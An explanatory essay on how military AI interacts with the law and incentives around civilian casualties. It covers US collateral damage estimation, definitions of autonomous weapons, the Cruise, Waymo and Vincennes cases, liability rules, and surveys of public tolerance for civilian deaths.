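# Military AI and tolerance for civilian harm in war

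## What counts as collateral damage, and what makes a weapon autonomous

Collateral damage is the death or injury of civilians, or damage to their property, caused by an attack aimed at a military target. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, permits some of it and forbids the rest. Armed forces have long relied on maps, intelligence files and lawyers to judge what is permitted. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to pick out possible targets from large amounts of surveillance data, and in some weapons to choose what to hit after launch.

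Civilian companies use similar technology under different pressures. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, its maker can be sued and can lose its licence and customers. A state at war avoids most of those consequences, and it may fear defeat more than the harm it causes. So there is some reason to suspect that states at war tolerate more civilian deaths from automated systems than companies do, and that competition in military AI makes this worse. Testing this suspicion first requires understanding the law, because it already allows soldiers to kill bystanders in circumstances where no company would be allowed to.

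### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies chiefly to wars between states. Article 48 contains the rule of distinction, which says that attacks may be aimed only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. The one large exception is that an army may also target civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, according to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law.

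The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), whose text appears in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker can expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the commander could reasonably foresee at the time, so a strike may have been lawful even if it unexpectedly killed twenty people, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

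Article 57 also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. According to an ICRC report on a meeting of experts, incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions *and* did not expect excessive harm. An army that skips a feasible check therefore breaks the law even if the strike would have passed the proportionality test.

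Several of the states that matter most here never joined the Protocol. In a 2001 list, the jurist Fausto Pocar named the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey among those that had not ratified it, and all six are still outside it. Iraq and Japan, also on the list, have since joined, and Russia and Ukraine are both parties. Customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it, still binds states outside the Protocol. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's study of that custom for the ICRC found that state practice establishes proportionality as a customary rule, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The American military states the rule for its own forces in almost the same words as the Protocol.

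Nobody has agreed on how much harm is "excessive". In April 2007 Wright, then on a legal course for US Army lawyers bound for Iraq, asked a panel whether there was any consensus on the word. The panelists were a senior legal planner from the Israeli military, an ICRC legal adviser and a prominent American commentator. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to "clearly unreasonable" to just "unreasonable". These are very different standards, since killing six civilians to destroy one ammunition truck might strike most people as unreasonable but still not shock the conscience of a hardened officer.

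### How an army estimates civilian casualties

Specialists differ so widely on the standard that an officer with minutes to decide can do little with it, so armies set their own numerical thresholds. A civilian casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is not allowed. The American version was called the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value", and it counted the injured as well as the dead.

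The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives an unusually full account of how such a number works in practice. The version that replaced it is classified, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. A slide in an earlier Joint Staff briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), summarizes the procedure in five questions. Can I identify the target? Who and what is near it? Could a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many civilians will the attack kill or injure? Is that excessive, and do I need to ask someone more senior?

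The first step is identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. Without it, the process stops. The analyst who estimates the damage only confirms that someone else has made the identification.

The analyst then draws a circle around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of any conventional weapon in the American arsenal, and looks for homes, schools, hospitals and other civilian objects inside it. If the satellite or aerial images are more than 90 days old, the analyst has to tell the commander about the added risk. If there are no civilian objects in the circle, the estimate is "low" and the strike can proceed without further restrictions on the weapon.

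If the circle is not empty, the analyst tries to shrink it by modelling a particular weapon. A bomb that bursts underground or inside the target building scatters fewer fragments, and a different aim point or direction of approach can also help. For people in the open, the limit is a less than 10 per cent chance of seriously wounding someone standing unprotected. At a later stage, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and instead checks whether the blast would damage the buildings around them.

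Only when these measures fail, or when the target has special features such as a civilian use of its own, does anyone count people. The formula is short:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The population figures come from tables that each regional command keeps for different kinds of building, by day and by night, unless there is better intelligence on the particular place. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, the distance and whether people are inside. For example, a house might have 1,500 square feet of floor, with a quarter of it, 375 square feet, within reach of the weapon. If such houses hold eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day (these densities are invented), a factor of 1.0 gives an estimate of 0.375 × 8 = 3 casualties at night and 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 by day, which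 rounds up to 1. If the cut-off value is 2, the analyst marks the target "day attack only".

If the estimate is instead above the cut-off at every available hour, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it. The threshold therefore determines who decides, but not whether the strike is lawful. A strike below the threshold can still be disproportionate if the target has little military value. The French military's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presented the French method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

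The estimate is less precise than it looks, and the Joint Chiefs warned officers never to present it as a precise casualty count. The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, and it counts people walking or driving past only if their presence is predictable. The instruction openly states that the method accepts more risk than the same military would accept in a training exercise. The most important weakness, mentioned in a footnote, is that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentifying the target, according to feedback from operations. If analysts wrongly label a family's house as a command post, a careful model of the blast does little to protect the people inside. Armies are now bringing AI into target identification.

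Whether a fixed cut-off value protects civilians at all is disputed. The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that such values are a "forcing mechanism", because without one, commanders need never discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before a campaign starts. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is rigorous and that it updates the method routinely. These claims are compatible, because a commander with a good estimate of how many people are likely to die must still decide how many deaths are too many. But a cut-off value can also become an allowance, with every strike below it treated as already cleared. The limit is not absolute either, and Defense Daily reported that General Lloyd Austin was known to give flexibility to commanders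 whose strikes a cut-off value would have held back.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Software can enter this procedure in two ways. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI lists the two as separate subjects.

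In a 2021 position paper, the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person switches it on, triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will come.

The American definition is similar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines them as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group could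 be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

A ship's defensive gun, such as the Phalanx on US Navy vessels, finds incoming missiles by radar and can fire on them by itself, since a sailor would often be too slow. It is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. The Pentagon classes such guns as "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons because the crew can stop them. It exempts them from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need, as long as they defend a crewed vessel against objects rather than people.

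Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target, can be autonomous or semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy, in service since around 1990, is autonomous because it searches for enemy radar emissions and dives on the source without an operator picking the particular radar. An operator piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 to a target and gave up control only for the final dive, so they were semi-autonomous.

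A program that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon on either definition, even if it strongly influences the outcome. The directive covers only weapon systems, and a program that ranks names or buildings does not fire anything. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves out too much. It proposes extra oversight for any system in which machine learning contributes to targeting decisions or advises on lethal force. Its examples include loitering munitions as well as Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Project Maven, both of which help to find targets. The paper has a point, because a person who approves a machine's suggestions all day is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept such suggestions without checking them enough, and a hurried approval may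 add very little human judgment.

Even among actual weapons, it is hard to say which are autonomous. A 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, the directive does not settle whether the operator has still selected the target. The article also describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but, according to the company, wait for an operator to approve each attack. How autonomous such a weapon is depends partly on an instruction, which an army under pressure can change much faster than it can build a new drone.

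The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many campaigners and diplomats prefer "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, so neither sets a minimum level of human involvement. A system's degree of autonomy is also a poor guide to the danger it poses to civilians. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea is highly autonomous but puts few civilians at risk, while a program that suggests addresses to strike in a crowded city may endanger thousands, even though it can't fire a weapon itself.

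### What "erosion of concern" could mean

The claim that war erodes concern for civilians can mean that an army accepts more civilian deaths. Evidence for this would be a higher limit on the deaths expected from a strike, or a change that lets lower-ranking officers approve strikes expected to kill many civilians. The total death toll is weaker evidence, because the limit applies to each strike separately. If an army keeps its limit at two expected deaths per strike and AI lets it attack a hundred targets a day instead of ten, the deaths it permits rise from 20 to 200 a day. An army may also set a higher limit because a target is more valuable, which proportionality allows.

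Concern for civilians can also erode through less checking, even if the casualty threshold stays the same. Analysts may spend less time on each identification, rely on older images or stop looking for reasons to reject the software's recommendations. Casualty estimates may even fall, because nobody has found the civilians. Because most incidents begin with a wrong identification, less checking could kill more people than a higher threshold would.

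An army can also investigate its strikes less. American doctrine calls for an assessment of collateral damage after a strike, and customary law obliges states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Investigations also improve later estimates, because planners who regularly undercount the civilians near a target can only discover the error by checking what happened. Without those checks, an army can keep reporting low numbers in the sincere belief that they are correct.

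The same questions apply to companies. For a carmaker, they are how many deaths the company or its regulator will accept, how much testing comes before a release, and who investigates a crash. An army or a company may do well on one of these and badly on another, so judging whether concern has eroded requires answering all three.

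## Driverless cars and warships: what a bystander's death costs a company and a state

Driverless taxis are a useful comparison for military AI because in both cases software controls a machine that can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Two American operators, Cruise and Waymo, have lost permission to drive because of mistakes their cars made. A Cruise car badly injured a woman, while Waymo says its cars hurt nobody.

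### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). She survived with what the trade publication Smart Cities Dive called traumatic injuries.

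The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, but left out the dragging. They tried to play a video that included it, but that part failed to play. They gave NHTSA the full video later that day. Their written report also left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The order applied only in California, but within days Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road everywhere (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless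 vehicles*, 2023).

The fines were small. NHTSA imposed one of $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024), and Cruise paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge, which prosecutors can revive if the company breaks the terms of a three-year agreement. Both penalties were for what Cruise had failed to report, not for the injury. Bloomberg reported that Cruise also settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only cause, but Cruise had spent the previous year trying to recover from it while its rivals expanded.

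California restricted Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, for much less. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then also stopped its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company told Fortune that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

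This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. It had stopped in May, reported that its cars had earlier driven into closed work zones more than a dozen times, and returned gradually from late July. On 30 November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no date.

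This is arguably too strict. Waymo counts 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing, and that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. But if the figures hold on freeways too, a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers could injure more people than it protects, so a company can face a penalty larger than the harm its machine does.

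### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy was protecting Kuwaiti oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War, and the Vincennes was firing on Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter, according to Judge Stephen Reinhardt's opinion in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a lawsuit by some of the victims' families. Iran argued at the International Court of Justice, in *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), that the airliner was on a scheduled flight inside the international civil air corridor.

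The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis has a setting in which it can fire without a person's order, but the crew was not using that setting. Captain Will Rogers gave the order to shoot, so Aegis was in effect working as a decision-support system.

Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later replayed the ship's data tapes. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing steadily along its assigned route and recorded a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use. But crew members told Rogers that the plane was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. One of them also reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The tapes contained no such signal from the airliner. The operator had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport and picked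 up a military aircraft on the ground there. Fogarty's team concluded that stress and expectation had probably led the crew to distort what was on their screens.

The correct information was also hard to read. The large displays did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to find out whether a plane was climbing or descending. The airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes, while the ship was in a gunfight. The crew trusted their own expectations over the machine's data, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. It is hard to know whether a fully automatic ship would also have shot down the airliner, since Aegis could measure a plane's height and speed but could not identify its type.

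The Navy disciplined nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. Ships with Aegis stayed in service, and the Navy built many more. There was less reason to withdraw Aegis than Cruise's taxis, because the system had mostly worked. But the Navy reached that conclusion about its own ship, and no outside regulator could have ordered the ship to stop sailing.

### Why the families could not sue

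Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state in its own courts unless the state consents. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the United States consented to many negligence suits, but one of the act's exceptions, 28 U.S.C. 2680(j), excludes claims "arising out of combatant activities of the military or naval forces" in time of war. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges in *Koohi* took "time of war" to include any significant armed conflict, and they dismissed the suit. They read the same exception into a separate law on claims against public ships.

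Reinhardt reasoned that Congress would have wanted such an exception because the prospect of paying damages normally makes people more careful, while in battle "bold and imaginative measures might be necessary to overcome enemy forces". He added that war creates innocent victims on all sides, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few harmed by American negligence. He also doubted that many Americans would want to punish servicemen for injuring enemy civilians while defending their own lives. He wrote that the families would have lost even if the Navy had shot down the airliner deliberately, because the exception depends on the kind of act and not on how carefully anyone performed it. Such an act could still be a war crime, but the exception would bar a claim for damages.

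The exception does not protect the American military in general. Reinhardt listed earlier cases in which courts had allowed lawsuits over a collision between a naval vessel and a merchant ship, and over an air disaster that arose from a military training mission. In the second case, an Air Force jet hit a United Airlines plane near Las Vegas in 1958, killing everyone on both aircraft. The passengers on that plane and on Flight 655 all died on civilian airliners because of mistakes by American forces. The families of the United passengers could sue the government because the mistake happened in training, while the families of those on Flight 655 could not because it happened in combat.

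The families of the Flight 655 victims also sued the companies that helped build Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, for defects in its design. Private companies have no sovereign immunity, but the Supreme Court had given military suppliers a separate defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

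The judges in *Koohi* borrowed the reasoning of *Boyle* but did not apply those conditions. They held that in combat neither the United States nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people in the line of fire. Without such a duty, there can be no negligence. A software company could therefore be liable for a fault in a taxi but not for the same fault in a missile system. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, and it has limits. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison.

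Other countries have similar legal protections. In 2009, a German colonel ordered an airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. Relatives sued the German state, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that Germany's law on official liability does not cover its forces in combat abroad.

### What states pay anyway

States often pay something without being legally obliged to. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over Flight 655, agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died: $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment was *ex gratia*, meaning the United States admitted no liability. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in *Koohi*, had already noted in 1992 that the government had paid the passengers' estates while making a point of not acknowledging any wrongdoing.

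Most civilians killed by American forces have no government able to take their case to an international court. Their families may get a condolence payment, a small sum that a commander can offer to express sympathy, but they have no right to one. In Iraq the usual maximum was $2,500 for a death and $1,500 for a serious injury, according to a 2007 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Senior officers could approve up to $10,000 in exceptional cases. The Foreign Claims Act, which compensates people abroad for harm such as accidents with army trucks, does not cover harm from combat.

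The woman whom Cruise's taxi dragged survived and reportedly received more than three thousand times the usual maximum payment for an Iraqi death. Incomes in Iraq were roughly a twentieth of American ones at the time, which explains only a small part of the gap. Politics also matters. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, killing three people and injuring more than twenty, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. China was a nuclear power whose cooperation Washington needed, so it had much more influence than Iraqi villagers did.

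### When it pays to deploy

A simple rule can describe how these costs affect a decision to use a machine. An organisation that looks only at its own gains and losses will deploy it if

gain > expected deaths × internalised cost per death

The internalised cost is the part of the harm that the organisation itself bears, through money, law, politics or conscience. A company faces compensation, fines, lost customers and the risk of losing its permit, while an army at war may face little more than a condolence payment, an internal inquiry and some diplomatic trouble.

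Suppose a hypothetical machine will kill two bystanders a year and is worth $30 million a year to whoever uses it. A company expects each death to cost it $10 million in compensation and to carry a 10 per cent chance that a regulator will close a business worth $400 million. The expected cost per death is therefore $10 million + 0.1 × $400 million = $50 million. Two deaths a year would cost the company $100 million, more than the $30 million it would gain, so it does not deploy the machine. An army expects each death to cost it only $100,000, or $200,000 a year, so it deploys the same machine.

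The rule also affects how much each spends on safety. Suppose a better sensor costs $2 million a year and cuts the expected deaths from 2 to 0.5. With the sensor, the company's costs are 0.5 × $50 million + $2 million = $27 million, which is less than the gain, so it buys the sensor and deploys. The army would save only 1.5 × $100,000 = $150,000 by preventing the same 1.5 deaths, so it does not buy the sensor. It ends up with a more dangerous machine, even though making it safer would cost a small fraction of what the machine is worth.

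But an army can field a dangerous machine without being indifferent to civilians. A second army might count every soldier's or bystander's death as a loss of $50 million. If the machine saves five of its soldiers a year, the gain is $250 million, well above the $100 million loss from two bystander deaths. This army fields the machine too, but it also buys the sensor, because preventing 1.5 deaths is worth $75 million to it. The decision to deploy is therefore weak evidence of how much an army cares about civilians, and its willingness to pay for cheap precautions is much stronger evidence. The gain from deploying is larger still if a rival has the same machine, since an army that holds back may lose the war.

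The company's decision also may not be the best one for everyone else. When American transport officials weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule, they value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, the machine without the sensor does $26 million of harm a year, slightly less than the $30 million it is worth, so the company is too cautious. The first army is far too careless, because the sensor prevents $19.5 million of harm and costs $2 million. Waymo's supporters could make the same argument about excess caution on California's freeways.

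The rule counts each death as a separate loss, but a company may survive ten crashes and go under after the eleventh. It also treats breaking the law as just another loss to weigh against the gains. Distinction and proportionality are supposed to be limits, so an attack that violates either one is illegal whatever it gains. The rule describes what an organisation has an incentive to do if nobody enforces those limits.

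### How well the contrast holds up

Companies have sometimes tolerated many deaths. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and this contributed to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018. The US aviation regulator then estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The regulator warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months after the first crash, a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator.

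GM, Cruise's parent, did something similar with an ordinary mechanical part. For about a decade before GM recalled the cars in 2014, its employees knew of a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Tobacco companies sold cigarettes for decades after they had good evidence that smoking kills.

These cases fit the rule better than the idea that companies care more than armies. A company's internalised cost is high when a death is visible and people can easily trace it to the product. An injury to a pedestrian under a taxi in San Francisco is highly visible, while lung cancer that appears thirty years later is much less so, and the deaths caused by GM's faulty switch looked for years like unrelated accidents. Companies also have a reason to hide harm, as Cruise did when it left the dragging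 out of its report.

States face consequences for civilian deaths that never appear in a court judgment. A German minister and the country's most senior soldier lost their jobs over the Kunduz airstrike, and the victims' families received about $5,000 each. Civilian deaths can also turn allies and local people against an army, and studies of past wars have tried to measure when this leads armies to hold back. Individual commanders can face prosecution too. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power stations, partly because of excessive harm to civilians. Russia does not recognise the court, so the immediate effect on the two men was mostly that they could no longer travel safely to countries that do.

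Such consequences are real but unreliable, because they depend on who the victims are, whether journalists find out and how much the state needs the goodwill of others. Killing civilians can even bring a state some advantage. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, and some historians think the attack helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them.

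Driverless cars and warships still differ in how much control outsiders have over machines that visibly harm bystanders. California's DMV took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road 22 days after one injury, and took Waymo's off the freeways after no reported injuries. It needed neither the companies' agreement nor a court finding of negligence. Nobody outside the American government had that power over the Vincennes, and the judges in *Koohi* thought Congress had deliberately chosen not to use the threat of damages to make sailors in combat more careful. An army at war can set strict limits for itself, such as a low civilian casualty threshold, but it can also loosen them whenever it decides the war requires it.

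## Studies of when states and voters accept civilian deaths

Researchers test whether war makes people more tolerant of civilian deaths mainly by comparing what states did in past wars or by asking ordinary people what they would do in an invented one. Past wars show real decisions, but they differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of any one factor. In a survey, researchers can change one number and keep the rest of the story the same, but respondents don't face the consequences of their choices.

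### Wars of attrition and conquest

The political scientist Alexander Downes assembled a data set of wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and recorded which states had practised "civilian victimization". He used the term for strategies in which states either target civilians or make so little effort to spare them that they kill large numbers of them. Examples include bombing a city and starving a population with a blockade.

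In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) offers two explanations for why states target civilians. One is desperation. In a war of attrition, losses mount because neither side can win quickly, and targeting civilians lets a government limit its own losses while it tries to force the enemy to quit. The other is conquest. A state that wants to annex land may see the people living there as a threat. His statistical analysis supported both explanations after accounting for other differences between wars. His main example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths from hunger and disease.

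Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies kill more civilians when they fight wars of attrition, and that in such wars they kill about as many as autocracies do, perhaps more. They did not appear to kill fewer in recent wars. This partly supports the idea that elected leaders, who answer to voters for dead soldiers, shift the harm of war onto enemy civilians. The United States did not target civilians in the 1991 Gulf War or the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War*, attributes this restraint to quick victories over much weaker enemies. The restraint might not last in a long war against a strong enemy.

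These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a blockade takes years to work and so lengthens the war. A bigger problem is that Downes studied strategies in which states target civilians or barely try to spare them, rather than collateral damage. A state willing to starve a city would presumably also accept more accidental deaths, but he did not test that.

*Tallying Collateral Damage*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, tries to separate collateral deaths from deliberate killings by counting collateral deaths only in the wars in Downes's data where nobody deliberately targeted civilians. It concludes that deliberate attacks are becoming less common while collateral damage is growing, partly because the law clearly bans targeting civilians but is unclear about collateral damage. The post admits that its measure is crude, but the vagueness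 of the legal limit on collateral harm, which must not be "excessive", gives some reason to think the explanation is right.

### Voters and an invented war with Iran

If elected leaders kill civilians to avoid losing soldiers, we would expect voters to accept the same trade. Older polls suggested that Americans had become less willing to do so. In September 1945, 23 per cent wished the United States had dropped many more atomic bombs on Japan before it had a chance to surrender. *Moral Character or Character of War?* (Valentino, 2016) reports that the figure was 2.5 per cent when the question was asked again in 2012. But the people polled in 2012 were judging a war that had ended long ago, in which they no longer had soldiers to save.

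*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, used an imaginary war to recreate the American choice in 1945 between invading Japan and dropping the atomic bomb. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacks an American warship in response to sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops on to Tehran, with 20,000 American deaths expected, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrendering.

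Respondents were split into groups that read about different strikes. Sagan and Valentino recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. When conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred the bombing. A nuclear strike that would kill two million was less popular than the invasion, according to Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017). But in every version, at least 59 per cent said they would support the president if he ordered the strike anyway. For the strike that would kill two million, 60 per cent said so, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

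Some respondents had motives other than saving soldiers. In another version, respondents could choose a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. About 41 per cent chose the deal, and 40 per cent still chose to kill 100,000 people. Most supporters of a nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government.

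A later experiment, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), varied the number of soldiers at risk. In autumn 2024, 2,957 American adults read versions of the same story. Depending on the version, the ground war would kill from 100 to 40,000 Americans, or the story did not mention losses. In the versions below, a nuclear strike would end the war with no further American deaths. The percentages come from the counts in the paper's supplement.

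| American deaths expected in the ground war | Chose a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Chose a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each figure comes from about 200 people, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. But the threat to American soldiers clearly mattered more than the number of Iranian dead. Raising expected American deaths to 40,000 more than tripled support for the smaller strike, while a twentyfold increase in Iranian deaths made hardly any difference until thousands of Americans were at risk. About a fifth of respondents would have killed 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers.

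Most people still refused, and about 70 per cent of all choices were for the ground war. The 45.9 per cent at 20,000 deaths is lower than the 56 per cent in 2015, but this doesn't prove that Americans have softened, because the later respondents were paid volunteers on a survey website, not a representative sample.

People's answers also depended on the options they were given. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million people, support for some kind of nuclear attack rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent once they could choose the smaller strike. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". A staff officer or software preparing a commander's options could make a bad strike look acceptable by listing it beside a worse one.

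All these strikes target a city, so the civilian deaths would be war crimes rather than collateral damage. Another experiment by Sagan and Valentino is closer to the choices officers make. In its scenario, American troops in Afghanistan could either shell a village, killing 200 civilians, or clear it house by house at greater risk to themselves. According to OpenGlobalRights, nearly three quarters of respondents chose shelling when it would save 50 American soldiers. When it would save only five, 50.5 per cent preferred the house-to-house assault, so almost half would have accepted 40 civilian deaths for each soldier saved.

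Sagan and Valentino report in *Not Just a War Theory* that Americans accept fewer collateral deaths when the target has less military value, as proportionality requires. They also found a strong bias towards American soldiers in how Americans apply that rule. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Force*, Schubiger and Dill tested military, moral and legal reasons against each other and reached a similar result, finding that only the wish to minimise American military deaths overrode both law and morality.

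### Does the wording produce the result?

Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery thought the Iran experiment had forced people into a choice they would never make for themselves. They repeated it and also let respondents describe in their own words what the United States should do. Most rejected both options and wanted negotiation, withdrawal or air strikes on military targets, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. More than 80 per cent at least somewhat agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents asked to think about law and ethics first were much less likely to approve the strike.

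*Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020) found that asking Americans in a survey for their preferences about war crimes made them worse at recognising their country's legal duties. Respondents who had just considered bombing an Iranian city were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than those who answered the legal question first.

This is a good reason not to say that most Americans want to bomb cities, but a weaker reason to expect them to stop a president who does. Voters in a war usually don't get to propose negotiations. They hear from a government that has often already ruled out the alternatives, and the Iran experiment measures fairly well how they might respond to that. Carpenter and Montgomery's results suggest that generals, journalists and members of Congress could change the response by talking about the law.

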